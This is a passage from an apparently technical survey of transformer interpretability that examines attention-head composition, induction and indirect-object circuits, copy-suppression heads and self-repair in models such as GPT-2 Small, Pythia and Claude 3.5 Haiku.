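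| Liu and colleagues | Unclear: may track content | Probably | Yes, by training | Yes, through the mask | Not tested |
| Farrell and colleagues | Yes, by training | Probably | Yes, by training | Yes, through the mask | Not tested |
| ASAC | Yes | Yes | No: the scores come first | Yes | Not tested |

The evidence is weakest in the error column. All five groups removed, randomised or added a schema, but none made it misrepresent attention in a specific way and checked whether control failed in the corresponding way. So if a component of an ordinary transformer fails this test, we can't yet compare it with a built-in schema that has passed.

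The experiment by Piefke and colleagues is the best guide to what an unplanned schema might look like, because the network learned its own use for the square. It suggests that a researcher shouldn't expect a neat copy of the attention pattern. A rough state would count as a schema if it carried more information about where heads attend than the rest of the residual stream does. More regular attention patterns would be weak evidence of one, since many training pressures could produce them.

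An unplanned schema should also matter most when the network has no easier way to determine where its heads have attended. In a transformer, this happens when the same content appears in several places, like the two occurrences of "dog" in the earlier example. A later head that depends on which one an earlier head attended to would benefit from a record. In a text where every word is different, the earlier head's output is a good clue to where it attended. Scrambling the schema should therefore disrupt later attention more in the text with the repeated word, and editing it to indicate the other "dog" should redirect later heads accordingly.

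## How does one attention head change where another looks?

Attention heads in an ordinary transformer change where later heads attend by writing to the residual stream, although no module was designed for this purpose. In several cases, researchers have identified the direction in the stream that one head writes and another reads. These cases are the simplest candidates for a model of attention that arose from ordinary training, but it is hard to tell whether the earlier head's output represents the later head's attention or only changes it.

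### Three kinds of composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier head's output:

- Query composition: the earlier head writes at the position the later head looks from, and so changes what the later head looks for.
- Key composition: the earlier head writes at a position the later head may look at, and so changes how well that position matches the query.
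- Value composition: the earlier head writes at a position the later head looks at, and so changes the content that the later head moves.

Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition doesn't change the later head's attention pattern, but makes the two heads act like a single head. For example, if two heads each attend to the previous token, the second passes on what the first copied, so together they carry information from two tokens back.

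As an example of query composition with invented numbers, suppose a head with d = 4 has the query (2, 2, 0, 0) and can attend to two tokens, whose keys are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both dot products are 2, and dividing by √d = 2 gives scores of 1, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If an earlier head's output at the query's position adds (0, −4, 0, 0) to the query, the second score falls from 1 to −1, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12.

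The earlier head could have done the same through key composition, by adding (0, −2, 0, 0) to the second token's key. A changed query affects where the later head looks from only one position, while a changed key stays in the cache and can affect where the head looks from every position after it. In both cases the weights depend only on differences between scores, so if the earlier head had lowered both scores by 2, the weights would have stayed at 0.5. To redirect attention, a head has to write something that changes one position's score relative to the others, but it doesn't need any information about the weights.

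Elhage and colleagues also proposed a composition score, which measures how much of what one head writes another head can read. For key composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV is the earlier head's OV matrix, W_QK is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. For query composition, the transpose of W_QK takes its place, and for value composition, the later head's own OV matrix does. If each head used a single direction, the score would be 1 when the later head read exactly the direction the earlier one wrote, and 0 when the two directions were at right angles. Because the score depends only on the weights, it shows whether two heads could communicate, not whether they do so on a given text.

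### Induction heads

The first circuit that Elhage and colleagues found with this approach uses key composition to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends to "Ada" and writes that the preceding token was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, an induction head forms its key at "Lovelace" from this information.
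3. The induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches positions that follow an "Ada", so the head attends to "Lovelace".
4. The head copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises its logit.

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing. The circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on knowing which words usually follow each other. (A software bug affected the original diagram of composition in this model. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

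Larger models contain looser versions of this mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced this to earlier heads that copy "Aunt" information to the first "Sally", and to later heads that attend to the names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the later heads' keys made the model suggest generic names for aunts instead. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that does something similar with rhyme. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because its query responds to the vowel sound and its key marks a line break that follows the same sound.

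An induction head depends entirely on a previous-token head to determine where it looks, but neither head needs information about the other's attention. The previous-token head always looks one token back, so its attention pattern contains almost no information to record. It copies the identity of each token to the next position, and the induction head looks for a position where the copied token matches the current one.

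### Keeping attention off a repeated name

The best-known example of query composition comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was higher than the repeated name's 99.3% of the time, and 3.56 higher on average.

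Wang and colleagues attributed most of this to 26 heads. The main ones are as follows:

| Heads | Look from | Look at | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Previous-token | word after first "John" | first "John" | that "John" came before |
| Induction | second "John" | word after first "John" | that "John" is repeated, and where |
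| S-inhibition | last word | second "John" | a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | last word | "Mary" | "Mary" |

The S stands for the subject of the sentence, "John". The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter removes the ordinary ones.

The researchers used path patching to find out what directs the name movers. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they ran the original again, but computed the name movers' queries as if one earlier head had produced its output from the copy. Four heads in the middle layers, the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect. Normally the name movers give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. When the researchers patched all four heads at once, the name movers gave more weight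 to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. For example, swapping the first two names inverts the position signal but leaves the name signal unchanged. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

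| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values fit the formula 2.31P + 0.99N fairly well, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals inverted, the model's output favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

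The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from other heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply it by value composition. Altering the position signal in those heads' output reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

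The circuit sometimes fails when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such sentences. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4%. The researchers don't claim to understand these failures fully, but the errors seem to concern which name to avoid, with no sign of a mistake about where any head is attending.

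### Narrow channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads known to work together in GPT-2 Small didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs, even though the score should reveal such partnerships directly from the weights. They got much clearer results by using the singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into components that each read one direction and write one direction. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 of these components.

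A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions in a stream of 768 dimensions. If the directions are random, the heads' composition score is about 0.036. If one direction the earlier head writes lies entirely within the space the later head reads, the score rises only to 0.039, because it also includes the other 63 directions, which overlap with that space only by chance. The score for the matching component on its own is 0.125.

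Merullo and colleagues found that a single component of each S-inhibition head usually dominated that head's connection to a name mover. In one head, this component's score was five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head they studied communicated with the S-inhibition heads through two components. They found no comparable channel for the key composition between previous-token and induction heads.

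Merullo and colleagues first tested these channels by deleting the most important component from one head's weights at a time. This typically reduced the name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John", measured by attention weight, by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect on its own. The reductions are modest, but the other three heads were still working. In a stronger test, they replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its channel and varied the vector's length and sign. At one extreme the name mover avoided the first name, and at the other it avoided the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Finally, they swapped the channels' contents between nearly identical sentences with different answers. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference, although the model switched to the other name in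 only 35% of cases.

The same channels help to select items from lists. In one task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Varying one channel could direct the name mover only to the first or last object. Varying three together could direct it to any object in a short list, with a separate region of the three-dimensional space for each object. The regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. When the researchers set the three channels to the region for the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the model's accuracy on four objects without intervention. The experiment shows that three numbers are enough to control where a head looks, but not that the model could have found the right region itself, since the researchers used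 the right answer to choose it.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the same decomposition to individual attention scores. Each component of the later head's QK matrix adds a positive or negative amount to a score. They discard as noise the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less. If the contributions were 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, for example, they would discard the last four, which sum to −0.5, and keep the first two. In GPT-2 Small, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 components remain, and often only two or three.

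The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that wrote in those few directions. They needed this filter because nearly every earlier head writes at least a little in the directions that a later head reads. The connections they found generally had a causal effect on the name task. The relevant components also changed from one input to another, so composition scores, which ignore the input, can't show which channel is in use. The analysis covered only cases where a head gave more than half its weight to one token, so it provides less evidence about heads that spread their attention widely.

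### Features that attract attention

A direction in the residual stream is easier to interpret if it corresponds to a feature a person can name. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* identifies small groups of directions in large language models where queries and keys match because they share a category or because the text links two items. QK attributions, developed by Kamath and colleagues, split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which lets researchers trace such matches in a single prompt.

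Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the choices (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". A "correct answer" feature was active at the tokens for 1945, and several heads used it in their keys. At the end of the prompt, the heads' queries reflected that a multiple-choice answer was due, which strengthened the match. The same heads also had a weaker tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed. They couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

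The "correct answer" feature is present before any head at the end of the prompt uses it, so an observer could predict from it where those heads will attend. But the feature represents whether an answer is correct, not how much attention it will get. In a prompt that didn't ask for a choice, 1945 could still be the right date even if hardly any head attended to it.

A feature that meant "this is relevant" in any context would be a better candidate for a representation of attention. Luger and colleagues looked for something like this in one of the multiple-choice heads, using HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's behaviour across many texts. In the examples they examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a quiz or a label in a classification task. But different features marked the relevant content in each case, and these features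 were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream. They became similar only after the head's key matrix had transformed them. So what they share seems to be part of the head's matching process rather than a general "attend here" signal that other components could read. The researchers checked only a handful of examples and were not certain that the head had a single function.

Another head in the same model attends to items that don't belong in a set. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each with four cities from the named country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this same-set suppression, and it results from the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly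 similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head turns them into queries and keys, the cosine is −0.47, while the cosine for cities in other countries is close to zero. A fixed pair of matrices can therefore produce this selective attention without any signal about attention.

On ordinary text, the head was harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. The "a" carried features for Zambia because an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and that earlier head's OV circuit writes those features. The later head was again attending to a different country, but this was visible only in the features at the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the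 median weight was 0.27, so the head did suppress attention from "Zambia", but something about Ivory Coast also contributed to the original 0.87.

This is a case of key composition in a current type of model, on text that wasn't designed to show it. The evidence for the later head comes from changing the text. The researchers identified the earlier head by where it attended and what it wrote. That is good evidence, but weaker than removing the earlier head and seeing the later head's attention change.

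### What a later head can recover

In all these examples, one head affects another through features of the text, such as a repeated name or a country. Heads don't pass on their attention patterns. A head's contribution to the residual stream at a given position is

W_O Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ is the value vector there. Only this sum enters the stream, not the weights, so a later head that needs to know where an earlier one attended has to work it out from the sum or from other information there.

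A head's output is a weighted average of token values, and sometimes that output is enough to work out the weights. Suppose an earlier head can attend to two tokens with values (4, 0) and (0, 2), and its output is (1, 1.5). The weights must be 0.25 and 0.75. Now add a third token with the value (2, 1). If the output is (2, 1), the head may have given all its weight to the third token, or half to each of the other two. A later component that reads only this output can't tell which.

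Two attention patterns a and b produce the same head output whenever Σⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)vⱼ = 0, so a later head cannot distinguish them from that output. With 64-dimensional values, such pairs always exist once a head can attend to more than 65 tokens. In shorter texts, the weights may be recoverable in principle, but a later head would have to separate the earlier head's output from everything else in the residual stream, and it would also need the value vectors from the other positions. Those vectors change with every text, so no fixed readout could convert the output into weights.

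Recovering part of an attention pattern is much easier than recovering all of it. A word that occurs only once reveals where a head attended, but a repeated word, like "dog" in the earlier example, does so only if the value vectors also contain position information. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 Small appear to move such information. Even then, averaging the values loses detail. If they represented position as a single number, equal attention to positions 10 and 30 would give the same result as full attention to position 20.

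A head may also write something distinctive whenever it attends. Kamath and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit and writes a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend to "banana" if the colour is wrong, for example red, and write a feature for discordant statements. Changing the "yellow" features to "red" in the queries of both groups made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and it flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

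A later layer that reads the "discordant statement" feature therefore receives evidence that a discordance head attended to "banana". But the feature also indicates that the statement is false, which is what the model needs to answer the question. The information about attention is present and has an effect, but there is no sign that the network uses it as information about attention.

Two heads can also have matching attention patterns without either one getting information from the other. The name movers in GPT-2 Small all attend to "Mary" because they receive the same signals from the S-inhibition heads. A researcher who found that one head's pattern predicted another's would have to rule out such a common cause.

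### Attention control without a model of attention

Composition meets the control criterion, because editing what one head writes predictably changes where another looks. The channels in GPT-2 Small are also compact, since editing one to three numbers can redirect a name mover's attention.

The position signal in GPT-2 Small comes closest to meeting the target criterion. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position, and the name movers then avoid attending to it. The signal could record either where earlier heads attended or where the repeated name first occurs, because these are the same position in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used.

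The name movers' response suggests that the position signal is about the name. Avoiding the first "John" gives the right answer because John is the subject, regardless of which heads looked there before. An experimenter could test this by forcing the duplicate-token heads to attend to "Mary" without changing the sentence. If the position signal followed their attention, it would be right about where they had looked but wrong about the sentence, and the name movers would avoid "Mary", the right answer. The mistakes on sentences that repeat both names also suggest that the signal is about the name, so they don't satisfy the error criterion, which requires a mistake about attention.

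There is even less evidence that the S-inhibition heads predict the name movers' attention. They act before the name movers attend, but their output is related to that attention because it helps cause it. If they also predicted it, their output should depend on how much attention "John" was about to receive. For example, they could write a weaker signal when something else was already stopping the name movers from attending to "John". But the inputs that Wang and colleagues traced carry only information about which name is repeated and where. As far as anyone has shown, the S-inhibition heads would write the same signal whether or not the name movers were about to attend to "John".

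## Do copy-suppression heads predict and correct earlier heads?

When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John, its negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found an explanation for why training would produce it. The head lowers the logit of almost any word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, and on average this improves the model's predictions. Before the model produces any output, the head corrects what earlier components have written, so it might seem to contain a model of what those components do.

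### Three steps

The head is called 10.7, which means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. Layer 10 is the second-to-last layer. After "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

1. Earlier components copy "love" from the text and predict it as the next word.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

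As a made-up example, suppose the model would otherwise give "love" a probability of 0.6, "war" 0.3 and all other words combined 0.1. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probabilities become 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The head more than doubles the probability of "war" even though it contains no information about the proverb.

McDougall and colleagues studied the 5% of predictions on web text where the head had the largest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the cases they sampled, a word from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions when the head ran, the head attended to that word more than to nearly all others, and its logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" was followed by "passwords", and the head lowered the logit of "Adobe".

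### Testing the mechanism

The researchers then tested the last two steps using the head's weights alone. For the OV circuit, they assumed that the head attended to a single token and calculated how its output would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "that". On real text, where the attended position also contains information from other words, the figure was 78.24%. The head often suppresses related forms too, such as "prison" after "prisons".

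To test the QK circuit, the researchers gave the head a query made from one token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting only that token. They compared this query with a key for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key belonged to the predicted token. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so this result could also come from a head that matches identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. To check this, the researchers built the query from a token present at the current position instead of one predicted there, and the match was much weaker.

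To find out how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and within that output they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. They measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's output probabilities, p, and the altered model's, q:

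D = Σ p log(p/q)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the head's effect that survives is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect replaced by its average)

and it came to 76.9%.

Copy suppression accounted for 82% of head 10.7's average benefit to the model's predictions, but only 45% when measured by the size of the head's effect on each prediction, whether helpful or harmful. The ablation also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though never as much as for 10.7. It left 10.7's attention weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that the model's predictions determine those weights.

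### What the head responds to

A separate experiment on the name task tested what directs the head's attention. Normally 10.7 and 11.10, another negative head, attend more to "Mary" than to "John". McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the two heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. The difference in attention weight between "Mary" and "John" fell to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. The negative heads' preference for "Mary" therefore depends on the name movers having copied "Mary". (The same dependence explains 39% of the self-repair in this task, because the negative heads have less to suppress when an experimenter removes the name movers.)

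It is less clear which part of the name movers' output matters. If the negative heads respond only to predicted words, the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" should be enough. Amplifying this direction in the negative heads' queries did increase their attention to "Mary". But when the researchers split the attention score into parts, the rest of the name movers' output contributed slightly more than this direction.

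The same gap appears on ordinary text. When the researchers recalculated the head's attention from the predicted words alone, they preserved only 25% of its effect. They raised this to 61% by grouping related words and fitting an adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended mainly to a capitalised word. The researchers suspect that these are also cases of copy suppression that their simplified version missed, but they don't know what the remaining signal represents.

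### Calibration and the origin of negative heads

Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate the model's probability on fewer words. Head 10.7 does the opposite. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final logits and measured how the entropy changed, and 10.7 stood out as the head that raised it most. They also compared the model's confidence with how often it was right, using a score of 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads made the model more overconfident, while 10.7 and two other negative heads made it less so. (The researchers also write that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident, which contradicts the rest of their analysis and may be a slip.)

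Negative heads may form during training because they reduce the model's overconfidence. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.99, but the word is right only 90% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the average loss is 0.47. Lowering the probability to 0.90 reduces the average loss to 0.33, because the loss is much smaller when the word is wrong. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration could instead be a side effect of something else the heads do.

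They offer two other explanations, which they also call speculative. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy too readily, and negative heads may form to restrain them. Alternatively, negative heads may form because the shared matrix in GPT-2 Small makes the model tend to predict that each token will immediately repeat. This second explanation can't fully account for negative heads, because they also appear in models that use separate matrices, such as the Pythia family.

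McDougall and colleagues suggested checking saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether suppression appears together with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a similar check on three Pythia models in *Copying Before Suppression*. For a period early in training, the models rank the repeated name above the right one in the name task. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, did worst after 2,000 training steps, when it ranked the right name higher in only 31.7% of sentences. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.80.

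The researchers also identified the head that does most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training and traced it back:

| | Lowest point | 1,000 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the second mention of the repeated name | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
| Output in the direction of the repeated name | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

They then put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, so the early model must already have contained a signal that the trained head could use. The experiment did not test whether that signal was the predicted name.

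This order fits the idea that negative heads form to restrain copying. It doesn't rule out the overconfidence explanation, since a model that copies too readily is also overconfident about the copied words. Dahiya and Blondin say they haven't explained why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may determine the order.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small further on the name task, for up to 100 passes through the data. The negative heads grew stronger, even though they oppose the right answer on this task, so training didn't stop them from suppressing correct copies. The name movers also grew stronger, so the negative heads may partly have been responding to stronger predictions of "Mary".

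### Evidence from other models

When a sequence repeats, some heads lower the logit of the token that came next the first time, which is the opposite of what an induction head does. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. Across several models, heads that did this on random tokens also tended to suppress the copied name in the name task, and in GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 scored highest on both. Random tokens have no meaning, so the suppression can't be specific to names or grammar. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two heads, both among the three that most strongly opposed the right name. Copy suppression was weaker in the Pythia models, and the researchers say they don't understand its mechanism in larger models.

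Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy-suppression heads in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads develop after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. This agrees with the later results on the 160-million-parameter model, whose lowest point came at about 4 billion tokens. In Pythia, unlike in GPT-2 Small, these heads improve performance on the name task. By the time they run, the model strongly predicts both names, and they suppress the wrong one, which has appeared more often. However, Tigges and colleagues counted a head as copy-suppressing if more than 10% of its effect remained after an ablation that keeps only copy suppression, which is a low threshold compared with the 76.9% for head 10.7.

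*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such heads specifically suppress false statements in a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters. The prompts stated a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. In GPT-2, a tenfold increase in the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But the gain came mostly from prompts where the subject's name contained the true answer, so the model could copy it from there.

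The researchers then replaced the falsehoods with true statements. If the heads detected falsehoods, amplifying the heads should have done little harm. But with the same tenfold increase in attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often answered "the" or "also" instead. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. Multiplying attention by ten is drastic, but the true answers in GPT-2 had already become less frequent at smaller multiples.

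Suppression in Llama-2 fits the three steps less neatly. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) identifies 28 heads that help this model avoid a forbidden word. The most important ones tend to lower the logit of whatever token they attend to, as 10.7 does, but their attention patterns vary. One head outside the group attended to the forbidden word more, and suppressed it more strongly, than one inside it. The OV half of the mechanism therefore seems to carry over to Llama-2 better than the QK half.

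Many newer models also have a broader kind of correction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, and both attention and feed-forward networks contributed to it. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so copy suppression must be at least partly a separate mechanism. A layer can cancel a fixed share of the previous layer's output without representing where any head attended.

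### Could this be a model of copying errors?

There is a reasonable case that head 10.7 models copying by earlier heads. When a name mover attends to "Mary" and copies it, 10.7 also attends to "Mary" and partly cancels the copy. It therefore uses the name mover's output to find the word the name mover attended to. This signal identifies only the copied word, not whole attention patterns. If the head developed because earlier heads copied too much, training may have given the signal the function of indicating copying, in Dretske's sense.

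The main objection is that the predicted word alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Suppose the model predicts a third "dog" in the text that already has two. An earlier head could have copied the word from either occurrence, or a feed-forward network could have recalled it from a familiar phrase. If 10.7 reads only the prediction, it will respond the same way in all three cases. In the QK test, the query contained a predicted word that no component had copied, and the head still matched it to the right token. Its attention resembles that of the name movers because it searches the text for the word they copied. On the present evidence, the head fails the target criterion.

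Part of head 10.7's query remains unexplained. That part also comes from the name movers, so it could carry information about copying beyond which word was copied. One test would be to produce the same prediction once through an attention head and once through a feed-forward network. If 10.7 attended more to the word in the first case, it would be receiving some information about how the prediction arose. Moving the source of the copy from one "dog" to the other would then show whether that information includes where the earlier head attended.

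The head suppresses correct copies as well as mistaken ones, so it doesn't model errors either. Making repeated words less likely can help predictions on average, even if nothing in the network represents which copies are wrong.

"Predictive correction" is also a misleading description, because the predictions come from earlier components and concern the next word. Head 10.7 responds to them after the heads that did the copying have already attended, and there is no evidence that it forecasts the attention of later heads. So it fails the prediction criterion too.

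Most of head 10.7's effect on the model's predictions goes directly to the logits, not through later heads. The main known exception is its effect on 11.10, the negative head in the next layer. When 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", 11.10 attends to "love" less, and if an experimenter removes 10.7, 11.10 suppresses the word more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect to this connection. Head 10.7 therefore regulates later attention a little, by changing the predictions that 11.10 responds to.

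When head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary", its mistake is about which word should come next, not about where an earlier head attended. Confusing the two occurrences of "dog" would not meet the error criterion either, because the head would lower the logit of "dog" in both cases.

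## Does a network notice when one of its heads is removed?

Removing an important head often hurts a model less than the head's own contribution would suggest, because later components change what they write and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It can happen without the network monitoring its heads. When an experimenter removes the name movers from GPT-2 Small, for instance, the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress. Self-repair therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has an internal record of what its heads are doing, which it would need to detect a failed head and bring in a replacement.

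### Measuring self-repair

If no later component depended on a head, removing it would lower the right word's logit by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as whatever separates this expectation from the actual result:

change in logit = −(direct effect) + self-repair

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 2.0 to the right word's logit but removing it costs only 0.8. Self-repair is then 1.2, and it might break down like this:

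| Contribution to the logit | With the head | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A suppressor that cancels part of the head's output | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Another head that copies the same word | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Everything else, after rescaling | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 4.4 | 3.6 | −0.8 |

More than half of the repair comes from the suppressor having nothing left to suppress. Only the other copying head takes over any of the removed head's copying.

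### Backup heads

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the name task are an early example. When the researchers removed the main name movers, these heads copied "Mary" more strongly than before, so the model still favoured the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again. Removing three name movers reduced the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the difference fell by another 0.57. (This is less than the 1.11 that the backup heads had added, perhaps because still later components compensated in turn.)

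The backup heads were already helping as a group, with a combined direct effect of 0.57, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup heads copying names in ordinary text. Training can also change a head's role. After Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the name task for three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct effect rose from 0.4 to 1.8. They didn't measure how this changed self-repair, and the effect is hard to guess. Head 10.10 may have less room to increase its output, but the negative heads also grew stronger, so removing the name movers could lift more suppression.

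McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads work differently from the negative heads, which also contribute to repair in this task. The name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. Negative heads suppress the word they attend to and backup heads promote it, so both effects weaken the prediction of "Mary" in the intact model. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, and the prediction recovers.

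Something similar may happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had ignored the name starts attending to it, but they left this for future work. The result suggests that changes in the other heads' attention patterns offset part of the intervention, but it doesn't show which heads changed or what they responded to.

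### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers of attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed. In their examples, when they removed attention layer 20, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

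They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is removed. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. How much each contributed depended on depth. When the researchers removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, so the image of heads growing back fits poorly there.

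Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could have contributed in GPT-2.

### Repair on ordinary text

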